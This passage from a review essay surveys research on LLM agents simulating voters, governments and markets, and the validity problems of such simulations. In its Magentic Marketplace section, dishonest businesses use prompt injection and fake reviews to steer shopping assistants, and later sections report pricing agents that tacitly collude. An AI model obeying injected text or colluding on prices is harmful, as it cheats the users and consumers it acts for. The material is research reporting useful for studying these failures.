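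GPT-3's results were impressive for their time, but the backstories included each person's party. It matched 97% of strong partisans' votes, which anyone could do by assuming that people vote for their own party. Among pure independents, it matched only 53% to 62% of votes, not much better than a coin flip.

Most later tests also used elections that the model might have read about. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem because its forecasts of 14 Senate races were frozen five weeks before the vote. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the answer, but it published its method. It gave 1,000 personas per state to a version of GPT-6. The resulting forecasts typically missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. They were right about the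 winner in 9 of the 14 races, and the polling averages were right in 10.

So the simulation did worse than the polls, though not dramatically, and the polls were also inaccurate that year. Polls can also improve as election day approaches. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) found that the final New York Times/Siena polls missed by an average of 2.1 points in six close races, though Emerson's missed by 7.15.

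Verasight's simulated voters leaned 5.7 points too Republican on average. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) simulated the House vote in the same midterms and erred towards the Democrats. It gave them a lead of 18.7 points when the polls had 8.7, and it lists leftward bias among the method's persistent problems. But Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, reported that the Democrats were on track to win by about 14 points, which makes the simulation about 5 points too high and the polls about 5 points too low.

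Researchers can't correct for political slant by subtracting a fixed amount. Accuracy also depends on the question. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that more information about each person improved predictions of their midterm vote but worsened predictions of whether they approved of Trump.

Simulated respondents also vary too little. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o each survey question 50 times with the same persona. For 57% of the combinations of persona and question, the answer never changed. Each persona has to represent thousands of people who share its six characteristics and still disagree, so its answers should vary more than one person's would. Even when the researchers told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered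 A every time. Training models to follow instructions seems to make this worse. The model still contains information about how people disagree, because asking it to estimate the whole spread of public answers at once cut the error by more than half.

Models also stereotype. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with two large surveys, and none predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple statistical method. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation among simulated Americans. Real left-wing and right-wing voters who distrust banks could unite against them, but a simulation with these stereotyped voters would probably not show that alliance. Among Verasight's simulated Senate voters, by contrast, the gaps between groups were mostly in the right direction but too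 small.

*AI polls are fake polls* raises a more basic objection, that a poll collects new information about what people think, whereas a simulated sample only predicts what a poll would find. Training data can't include what people will think after they have lost their income to AI.

### Opinions from experience

*From Heard to Lived Opinions* tries to avoid this problem by having agents form opinions from what happens to them in the simulation. It simulates 20 households, all using Llama 3.1 8B, for 150 steps. At each step, a household's prompt includes its persona, prices and wages, other households' recent opinions and its own last opinion. The prompt also includes the household's cash, its latest tax and benefit payments, and whether it gained or lost overall from those payments. The household then chooses how much to work and how much to consume (low, medium or high for each) and writes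 its opinion of society, and its next prompt includes the consequences.

A separate model scores each opinion from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The researchers calculate polarisation as

polarisation = 4 × d × p × n

where d is the distance between the average positive score and the average negative score, and p and n are the shares of households in the two camps. If ten households average 0.8 and the other ten average −0.8, polarisation is 4 × 1.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.6. With 18 households in one camp and 2 in the other, it drops to about 0.6.

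Polarisation was higher when wealth was more unequal, as in American data. But the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.22, depending on how strong an opinion had to be to count as positive or negative, so inequality accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in polarisation.

It is hard to tell what difference the economy made. The researchers say such patterns become visible only when agents live in an economy, but they don't report a run with conversation alone. The prompt also tells households to consider their finances when giving opinions, which may be why their opinions depend on money. But when the researchers removed a similar instruction, which told struggling households to work hard, the amount poor households worked barely changed.

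The opinions have no political consequences either. A household that finds the tax system unfair can't vote against it, and the government pays everyone the same basic income however much tax it collects.

### Elections, bills and lobbyists

*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) takes voters from this same economy and adds elections, a parliament, a civil service and lobbyists. It tests four fairly small open models.

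One test uses a rule from political science. If a district elects M winners and each voter has one vote, support should concentrate on at most M + 1 serious candidates, because voters don't want to waste their votes. The researchers measure this concentration with the effective number of candidates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. Two equally popular candidates count as 2, and a 60–30–10 split counts as about 2.2.

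The agents voted, saw the totals and voted again. When there was one seat, the effective number of candidates in the second vote was between 1.5 and 2.5, close to the predicted 2. But it also fell to between 2.2 and 2.6 under proportional representation, where voters have much less reason to abandon a small party. The agents' behavior seems more like following the crowd than voting strategically.

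With all four models, richer voters tended to support conservative parties, as they do in reality. But the voters were prompted to choose the policies most favourable to their own economic circumstances, so this result is unsurprising.

Onami and colleagues also simulated real lower-house elections in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, South Korea and Japan. They judged the match in four ways, and these are the results for the best model, gpt-oss-20b:

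| Test | Countries passed |
|---|---|
| Picks the party that won the most seats | 2 of 7 |
| Ranks the parties roughly correctly (rank correlation above 0.6) | 4 of 6 |
| Effective number of parties within 1 of the real figure | 4 of 7 |
| Mismatch between votes and seats within 1 point of the real figure | 2 of 7 |

The ranking test leaves out the United States because the simulation included only two parties there, and all four models picked the wrong party. The prompts also gave voters the results of the previous election, so an obvious baseline is to assume that every party repeats its last result. The paper doesn't report how accurate that baseline would have been.

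The parliament is more original. It considers 100 invented bills. A committee can drop, shrink or expand a bill, and a government department negotiates the budget. Lobbyists brief legislators, not always truthfully, and offer them campaign money. The researchers removed one factor at a time and counted how many bills switched between passing and failing. Removing party discipline changed the result for 29% of bills, and removing the interests of legislators' districts changed it for 20%. Removing the committee, the lobbyists or the civil service changed it for 16% to 18%.

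These numbers are hard to interpret, because a language model can answer differently each time, and some bills would probably have a different outcome if the simulation were rerun unchanged. The paper doesn't report how many. If it were 15%, the lobbyists and civil service would hardly matter. The largest effect, that of party discipline, also changed direction between models. It raised the share of bills that became law by 20 points with Gemma and lowered it by 12 points with Qwen.

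Lobbying had its clearest effect on the legislators played by Qwen. They cast about 90% of their votes in favour of a bill after a briefing from a group that would gain from it, and about 30% after a briefing from a group that would lose. They barely considered their own districts' interests. Adding campaign money to the briefings changed little, perhaps because money matters less than persuasion, or because a language model has no campaign to pay for.

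### Force, obedience and taxes

PoliticalSim has lobbyists and officials who ask for inflated budgets, but no police or army, and its citizens cannot disobey laws. A few other simulations include some of what PoliticalSim lacks. Agents in *Artificial Leviathan* (2024) can rob each other, or submit to a stronger neighbour in return for protection. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) includes a scenario in which citizens may rebel and the government decides how to repress them. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) tests for corruption among agents that play institutions such as a treasury and a parliament.

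*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) has the most informative results on coercive power. It adapts an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people. Four agents share a pool of $120, and each can normally take up to $30 per round. Whatever remains then doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left.

In the equal version, all four agents choose at once. In the second version, one agent is a boss, who chooses last after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last, but can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool, and can lie. Borah tested eleven models and gives detailed results for six, with five runs of each version per model:

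| Who has extra power | Runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 27 of 30 |
| A boss | 14 of 30 |
| A king | 7 of 30 |
| A king who can lie | 4 of 30 |

The kings' greed was mostly bad for them too. An agent's payoff each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who takes all $75 earns 25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns 5 + 15 = 20 and the pool refills, so it could earn 240 over twelve rounds.

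Kings that used GPT-4o mini took an average of 96% of what was left and ruined the pool almost immediately, so the problem is partly poor planning. The pool survived every time with GPT-4o as king and never survived with GPT-5. Borah deliberately left out personas, so the experiment shows how these models use power, not how people would.

The king's subjects can't revolt or leave. The pool regrows without anyone's work, so the king is like a ruler funded by oil. No version of the experiment makes him depend on his subjects' labour. The experiment therefore can't show whether that dependence would restrain a ruler. Rulers' dependence on taxes is central to the gradual disempowerment argument, but none of these experiments isolates it.

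Refusing orders is also difficult to simulate. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier replication of Stanley Milgram's experiments in which language models, like many of the human participants, gave a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks because an authority told them to. In *PAVE*'s own traffic simulation, agents break rules for good reasons, such as escaping a fire, but even then they obey a police officer. That may be sensible in traffic, but simulated police this obedient would never refuse a dictator's orders, so the simulation would lack one of the restraints in Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

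### Elections have results

Election predictions can be checked against real results, and Verasight's simulated voters were wrong about five of 14 Senate races. But if a simulated government closes schools and ignores protests once its tax revenue comes from AI and it no longer needs its citizens' labour, there is no real outcome to compare it with, because every modern state so far has needed that labour.

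Predicting elections well wouldn't tell us much about how a model would do on the second task. Many voters stick with their party, so a model can get many votes right by repeating each voter's last choice. The second task depends on what ministers, generals and officials would do in a situation that none of them has faced, and some of the closest descriptions in a model's training data may be science fiction.

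Even the oil-rich states that Kulveit and colleagues cite as a precedent still need human soldiers and clerks. Oil-rich states also differ in how they treat their citizens, as Norway and Saudi Arabia do. How a simulated government behaves once it no longer needs its citizens' taxes may therefore depend mostly on the courts, elections and police that the simulation's designer gave it.

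## When is a result produced by the model or the set-up?

If a simulated government turns against its citizens, it might be because it no longer needs their taxes, which is the effect the researcher wants to study. The cause might also be the choice of language model, the wording of a prompt, or the lack of a court in the code. Researchers can often tell these causes apart by changing something that shouldn't matter and running the simulation again.

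*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which LLM agents played people and interacted with each other. In 15 of them, all the evidence was subjective. A person, or sometimes another language model, judged that the agents were believable or that the result resembled a familiar social pattern. Twelve studies relied mainly on a comparison with human data, and four more used one as supporting evidence. Only one used internal consistency, such as whether the result holds when the settings change, as a main test.

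The review also found studies that tested the wrong thing. For example, some simulations of social media are meant to show how a platform's algorithm affects its users. These studies compared the style of the simulated posts with that of real ones, but the algorithm's effect depends much more on who reacts to whom.

The preprint says that none of the studies did the necessary sensitivity analysis. The journal version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), is milder. It says that about half the studies made some objective outside comparison, but that most relied on a single run. One person classified all the studies, and the search ended in March 2025, so these counts are rough and somewhat old. Some newer work is much more careful, such as the Nepali town study, which had 91 usable runs.

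### Swapping the model

The agents in a simulation usually all run on the same language model, so the model's quirks don't average out. Saving too much has little effect on the economy when one household in a hundred does it, but it causes a slump when all of them do.

*Shachi* reran EconAgent with different models but kept the 100 households, the 240 months and all the rules, which makes it a clean test of the model's effect. The level of unemployment at a given rate of inflation varied between models, and so did the amount of output that went with a given rise in unemployment. The paper doesn't report how many times each model was run, so chance may explain some of these differences. But the Nepali town also changed when its creators replaced Qwen.

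One check is to use several models from different companies and keep only the findings they share. In the EconAgent rerun, that leaves the signs of the Phillips curve and Okun's law, and Itkin got the sign of Okun's law from coin flips. The findings that survived were therefore also the least informative. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they learn from much of the same text and can share mistakes.

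### Changing the rules of exchange

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the agents and changed the market around them. Four buyers and four sellers can each trade one item per period. The item is worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers, and it costs the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible outcome is three trades, with a total gain of

(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120

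Chupilkin tried five sets of rules. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and the code matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and each buyer picks one. A posted-bid market reverses these roles. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive in random order and accept an existing offer or make their own. In bilateral bargaining, the code pairs buyers and sellers at random and each names one price.

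The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved.

| Rules | All four models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Posted offers | 66.5% | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
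| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

Gemini was the worst trader of the four in the double auction but the best in bargaining, so a researcher who tried only one of these would get a misleading picture of its ability. The rules also determined who benefited. Buyers got 84% of the gains when sellers named the prices, and 14% when buyers named them. If the buyers were employers and the sellers were workers, the same agents could support opposite conclusions about which side AI favours, depending on who set the wage.

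The random pairing of buyers and sellers alone accounts for about half of the 32-point gap between bargaining and the call market. Even if everyone in the bargaining market names their true value or cost, the buyer who values the item at 50 will sometimes be paired with the seller whose cost is 85, and they can't trade. Averaged over all possible pairings, the total gain is 101.25, or 84% of the maximum, so Gemini's 81% is close to the best that any agents could average. This calculation takes a few minutes and separates the effect of the rules from that of the agents. To find out whether a conclusion depends on the rules, the researcher still has to rerun the simulation under different ones.

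### Rewording the same persona

A language model's answer depends on how the prompt looks as well as on what it means. In a simulation, one agent's answer becomes part of the next agent's prompt, so a small difference in one answer can grow.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 3 each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, written either as a paragraph or as bullet points.

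With GPT-5.2, the bullet points lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. A study that tested only DeepSeek would have found almost no effect from formatting. A group that always cooperates earns three times as much as one that never does, so formatting could largely determine whether a simulated society looks rich or poor.

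Other details mattered much less. Changing how the prompt displayed the results of earlier rounds had only small effects. In a second simulation, 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a social network, and the length of their memory made no detectable difference. Showing them ten posts at a time instead of five raised the share of their interactions with like-minded agents from 54% to 57%.

A good simulation should produce that last effect, because real platforms also choose how many posts to show. Bullet points in a persona don't correspond to anything in the world, so they shouldn't change the result. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state their claim, decide in advance which changes it should survive, and try several versions of the set-up on more than one model. Passing this test doesn't make a simulation accurate, since an agent that always defects would pass easily.

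### Agents that are too alike

A model tends to give its most likely answer, so agents that share a model make similar choices. In 2025, Wang and colleagues drew attention to the flattening of groups, in which a model portrays members of a social group as nearly interchangeable. If every simulated pensioner opposes automation and every simulated student supports it, the gap between the groups might look plausible, but the simulation has no pensioners who support automation and could persuade the others.

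Better models may not help. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a line of research in which more capable models are more deterministic.

Too little variety can also produce false findings. Suppose the averages of two groups of 100 differ by 2.5 points. If individuals vary with a standard deviation of 17, the difference is about one standard error, which could easily be chance. If the standard deviation is only 7, the same difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which is statistically significant by the standard most journals use.

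Something like this does happen, though low variety may not be the only cause. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Cui and colleagues, who reran 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant in people. The second figure makes the first much less impressive, because a method that finds an effect almost everywhere will find most of the real ones.

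Researchers can catch this by comparing the spread of answers with human data, both overall and within each group, before they test for any effect. Experiments that showed no effect in people are also useful, since a good simulation of them should show none either.

### Remembering the textbook

Language models are trained on text that describes the classic economic experiments, including what people did in them. An agent might therefore reproduce that behavior without going through anything like the process that led people to it.

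The best-documented dispute over whether a result comes from the model or the set-up concerns the naming game. Two agents each choose a symbol, such as F or J, and both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. They then play again with new partners. Eventually the whole population uses the same symbol, though no agent is told that there is a population.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspected that the agents were repeating the research literature. They showed 14 models the rules and asked whether the models recognised them. Most named a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also pointed out that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options after a match, which makes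 later agreement more likely.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original experiment, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. When they asked models how many players there were, every answer was two. An agent following the textbook advice for two players would keep using its first successful symbol, so different pairs would settle on different symbols and the population would never agree. Small groups of stubborn agents could also overturn an established symbol, which shouldn't happen if the agents were following a memorised script.

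This defence of the group result is convincing, but it works because the naming game has no correct symbol to remember. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that this isn't true of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In their informal trials in early 2024, most models gave existing research as the basis for their choices.

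Disguising a familiar game probably isn't enough. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) notes that paraphrased and even translated test questions can inflate a model's score. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a new game, though researchers would then need to run it with people too. However, a model that has read about an experiment won't necessarily imitate it, as Horton and colleagues' dictator games showed.

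Another option is to simulate an event that happened after the model's release. *Shachi* did this with the American tariff announcement of April 2025, using two invented shares, one in an established chemical company and one in a young technology company. Among the real shares that the researchers chose for comparison, the chemical shares fell by 16% to 20% and the technology shares by 7% to 16%.

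In three of the four versions, the agents wrongly preferred the chemical share. They switched only in the fourth version, where they read daily news articles, including one with the headline "Dow Tumbles 2,200 Points". The model couldn't have remembered the crash, but it could read about it in the prompt. The articles may also have contained clues about which companies would suffer most.

### Too agreeable and too sensible

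Companies train chatbots to give answers that people rate as helpful. This rewards politeness and sound reasoning, which people do not reliably show.

Agents often seem nicer than people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* cites research in which models were more cooperative and altruistic than human players. Larooij and Törnberg report that in OASIS, the simulated social network, an early like or dislike swayed later agents more than it sways people.

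*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that successive GPT models came closer to the textbook definition of rational choice, and Hullman and colleagues say that models often fit economic theory better than people do. Greater rationality would help explain why some simulated share markets in earlier experiments had no bubbles.

In a simulation of AI and power, these two tendencies could cause different errors. Agreeable workers would resist too little when an employer replaces them. Very rational employers might replace workers too quickly, without the habit, loyalty or office politics that slow real firms down.

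None of this proves that helpfulness training is responsible, since newer models also differ in size and training data. A direct test would be to run the same simulation with one model before and after that training, which is possible because some developers release both versions. Researchers can also tell a few agents to be stubborn, but then they have chosen how much resistance the simulated society contains, which may be what they wanted to measure.

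### Guessing what the experiment is about

Human volunteers sometimes work out what a study is testing and behave as they think they should. Agents could do the same, even in a completely new experiment that the model cannot remember from its training data.

There is less direct evidence on whether models recognise the experiments they are in. In one of the share markets, Gemini 3 Flash used a price formula that nobody had given it, so models can recognise an experiment without help. Most of the models that Barrie and Törnberg tested recognised a coordination game, but only after being asked whether it resembled a theory in social science, which is a strong hint. Flint Ashery and colleagues object that a model which recognises a game when asked may still follow its instructions literally while playing.

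Ye and colleagues found that describing the Prisoner's Dilemma in moral terms made agents cooperate more, though the payoffs were the same. This shows how easily a description can push agents towards the behaviour a hypothesis predicts. It doesn't show that the agents had guessed the hypothesis, because people might respond to moral language too.

A better test would use two prompts with the same facts and payoffs, one hinting that the researcher expects cooperation and the other that the researcher expects conflict. If the results follow the hints, the simulation is measuring how readily the model does what the researcher seems to want. Researchers could also show the prompt to a fresh copy of the model and ask it what result they are hoping for. Hu and colleagues gave their simulated workers anxiously worded prompts, from which the model could probably have guessed that the study was about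 retraining.

### Counting messages as separate worlds

A simulated economy counts as one observation, even if it contains a thousand agents. The agents see the same prices and react to each other, so an early accident that causes a slump affects all of them. A researcher who treats each agent or message as an independent observation will be far too confident in the results.

There is a standard formula for how much independent information such data contain:

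effective observations = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of observations, m is the number from each run, and ρ is how strongly observations from the same run resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Chupilkin recorded 1,000 market periods, five from each of 200 separate markets. If ρ were 0.5, these periods would be worth about 333 independent observations, and if ρ were 1, only 200. Chupilkin calculated the error bars by resampling whole markets, which accounts for the resemblance between periods in the same market.

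When runs are long, even a small correlation ρ between messages from the same run matters. If ρ is just 0.01, 10,000 messages from one run give about as much information as 99 independent ones, and estimating ρ requires more than one run.

*Shachi* shows how a few runs can mislead. In a set of role-played conversations, the average score for how well agents got on fell from 3.36 to 2.88 when the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to 2.80 when they kept GPT-4o mini but told the agents to be stubborn. They treat both drops as real effects, but they ran each version only three times, and the original version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.62. Each drop is less than one and a half standard errors, so either could be chance. The researchers also changed the model's randomness setting when they switched to Gemini.

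Ye and colleagues ran each version 30 times and counted each run as one observation, but the Nepali town had only one six-month run.

Cost is a weak excuse for running a simulation only once. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that 100 agents making 100,000 calls to a cheap model cost about $5 at June 2025 prices, so ten repeats would cost $50. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats of each combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With a stronger model, at $100 per run, the same exercise costs $100,000 (Larooij and Törnberg give half a million, which seems to be an arithmetic slip). Many university groups can't afford $100,000, but they could run the full set with a cheap model and repeat only the most important comparisons with an expensive one.

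### Weren't the old rules arbitrary too?

Defenders of these simulations can fairly say that agent-based models always rested on arbitrary rules. Larooij and Törnberg agree that modellers often assumed whatever behaviour seemed sensible to them. Other researchers could almost never replicate the results, and a few published findings turned out to come from software bugs. Ye and colleagues accept that every method is sensitive to its design, but argue that other fields have developed routines for handling this, and that simulations with language models need their own.

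In older simulations such as Schelling's, the rules are visible. Anyone can change an agent's tolerance from 30% to 50%, leave everything else alone and see what happens to the neighbourhoods. A language model also has some tendency to stay or move, but it depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. Changing "slightly tolerant" to "fairly tolerant" in the prompt may alter the agent's behaviour in other ways. The company that runs the model can also change it, and Chupilkin warns that repeating the market experiment later may give different figures for this reason. Researchers can avoid this by downloading an open model and keeping a copy, but they still can't read how it decides to stay or move.

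Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these simulations are too complicated to explain how something works and too poorly tested to count as data. They see more promise in using them early on to try out ideas. This is a little too pessimistic, because researchers can partly recover the hidden rule by fitting a small statistical model to the language model's answers, as Itkin did with DeepSeek. Other people can then read and adjust that statistical model.

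But a recovered rule describes the model's behaviour only in the kinds of situation the researcher sampled. According to the review's journal version, models can become erratic in situations unlike their training data. An economy run mostly by AI would be one such situation. A hand-written rule for that economy would also be a guess, but readers could see exactly what the modeller had guessed.

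## What happens in markets where AI agents act for people?

In a simulation, AI shopping assistants and automated sellers have to behave like the products companies will deploy, not like people. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) treats them as "a completely new kind of economic agent" that needs its own behavioural research.

The incentives and market rules have to be realistic too. An experiment that uses the right model can still mislead if, for example, real agents will see their rivals' prices and the simulated ones don't.

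### Selling a broken bike through Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came unusually close to a real deployment because participants exchanged real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its Claude model interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person's answers went into their agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack, and no human could step in, even to approve a deal.

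Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants carried out only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They brought in the goods and exchanged them. Participants learned which market was real only after filling in a survey.

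The random assignment makes the results persuasive. Someone who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other had the same belongings and instructions in both. In the table, the p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
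| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

These differences are large for a market where the median price was $12. The average participant in the real market made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, someone with Haiku would have lost about $14 of a $100 budget on prices alone. In one case, a seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

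The money Haiku users lost on prices went to whoever they traded with, so the better model mostly moved money between colleagues. Opus users' extra deals may also have come partly at Haiku users' expense. Anthropic didn't run a market with only Haiku agents, so we can't tell whether weaker agents trade less in general or only when competing with stronger ones for good deals. The price estimates are also a little less certain than the random assignment suggests, because the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic notes that if Opus was better at finding opportunities, the figures might overstate its effect on prices.

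Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on sale prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' asking prices. Items from sellers who gave this instruction sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts affect how well their agents perform.

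The survey gave little sign that people noticed when they had the worse agent. Participants saw their results from all four markets and rated deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

Anthropic concludes that people disadvantaged by such a gap might not realise it, which would make the loss harder to resist. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are weaker evidence. They leaned towards Opus, which 17 of the 28 people preferred, and with so few people the usual statistical test would have detected a preference only if at least 20 had preferred the same model.

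The participants were also volunteers from the company that makes the models, and they were trading with colleagues. One asked his agent to be nice. Strangers or companies might give their agents very different instructions.

Tomašev and colleagues had already warned that people with weaker assistants could get worse deals. They also expect assistants to negotiate far more often than people do, which would give the better ones more chances to gain. In Project Deal, being represented by Haiku cost a buyer about 12% of the average price. That is a minor loss on a second-hand snowboard, but if assistants one day negotiate rents and wages, a 12% penalty for having the cheaper model would be a serious source of inequality, and richer people could more easily afford a better one.

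### The restaurant that replies first

Nobody in Project Deal was trying to cheat. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, simulates a market where businesses have their own agents and some of them cheat.

In the larger version, 100 customers each send an assistant to deal with 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. One customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. Her assistant searches for restaurants, messages some of them to ask about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one. Each assistant tries to maximise

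utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, their value is $22. Paying $10 at the right restaurant gives a utility of 12, and paying $10 at a restaurant without live music gives −10. Real diners would probably be more forgiving about the band.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. When assistants had to write their own searches, the leading models still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right food and ignores amenities.

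Customers did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total utility by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many the search returned.

All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, though in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was about 4.5-fold. Taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, but a restaurant that knew about this habit would have more reason to spend money on replying faster than on improving its food. The simulation can't show whether restaurants would respond that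 way, because its businesses don't learn from past sales.

The cheating businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, made-up reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Some used prompt injection, hiding text that looked like an instruction to the assistant to choose their restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the strongest injection sometimes worked on Gemini. When a cheating business used injections, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent it every payment. People with weaker assistants could therefore lose money to dishonest sellers as well as to better negotiators.

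These models are all at least a year old, and there is less evidence about newer ones. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents from September, treats overcoming the first-proposal habit as a precondition for measuring a model's preferences. That makes sense, because an agent that takes whatever arrives first reveals nothing about how it weighs price against quality.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) measures each sales trick by how much more it lets a seller charge without losing the sale. Its shopping agents responded to some tricks and not others, and the pattern didn't simply match people's. They still strongly favored options that came first. In Magentic Marketplace, the order of search results had barely affected the leading models' choices, so newer models haven't clearly improved on this.

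### Sellers that keep prices high

Businesses can also use agents to set prices. Competing sellers who agree to keep prices high are usually breaking the law, but they can sometimes reach the same prices without communicating if each learns that cutting its price will lead the others to cut theirs. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Fish and colleagues told two GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or letting them communicate except through their prices. Prices settled well above the competitive level, and a later version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2. When the prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The researchers also went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent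 then set a higher price, by about 5% of a monopolist's markup.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested what happens when the sellers use models from different companies. Four sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and customers can buy from any of them or not at all. If each seller sets the best price for itself given the others' prices, the price is 1.33 and each earns about 0.08 per round. If all four acted as a single monopolist, the price would be 2.05 and each would earn 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, so cheating is tempting. Lee measures collusion as

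share of the monopoly gain = (profit − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08)

which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. Lee used the cheapest type of model from each of four companies, on its lowest reasoning setting, and ran each mix of sellers 20 times for 200 rounds. The last column measures how much customers benefit from the market. It would be 1.02 at the competitive price and 0.36 at the monopoly price.

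| Sellers | Average price | Share of the monopoly gain | Benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 0.50 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 0.24 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 0.86 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0.29 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 0.35 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 0.98 |

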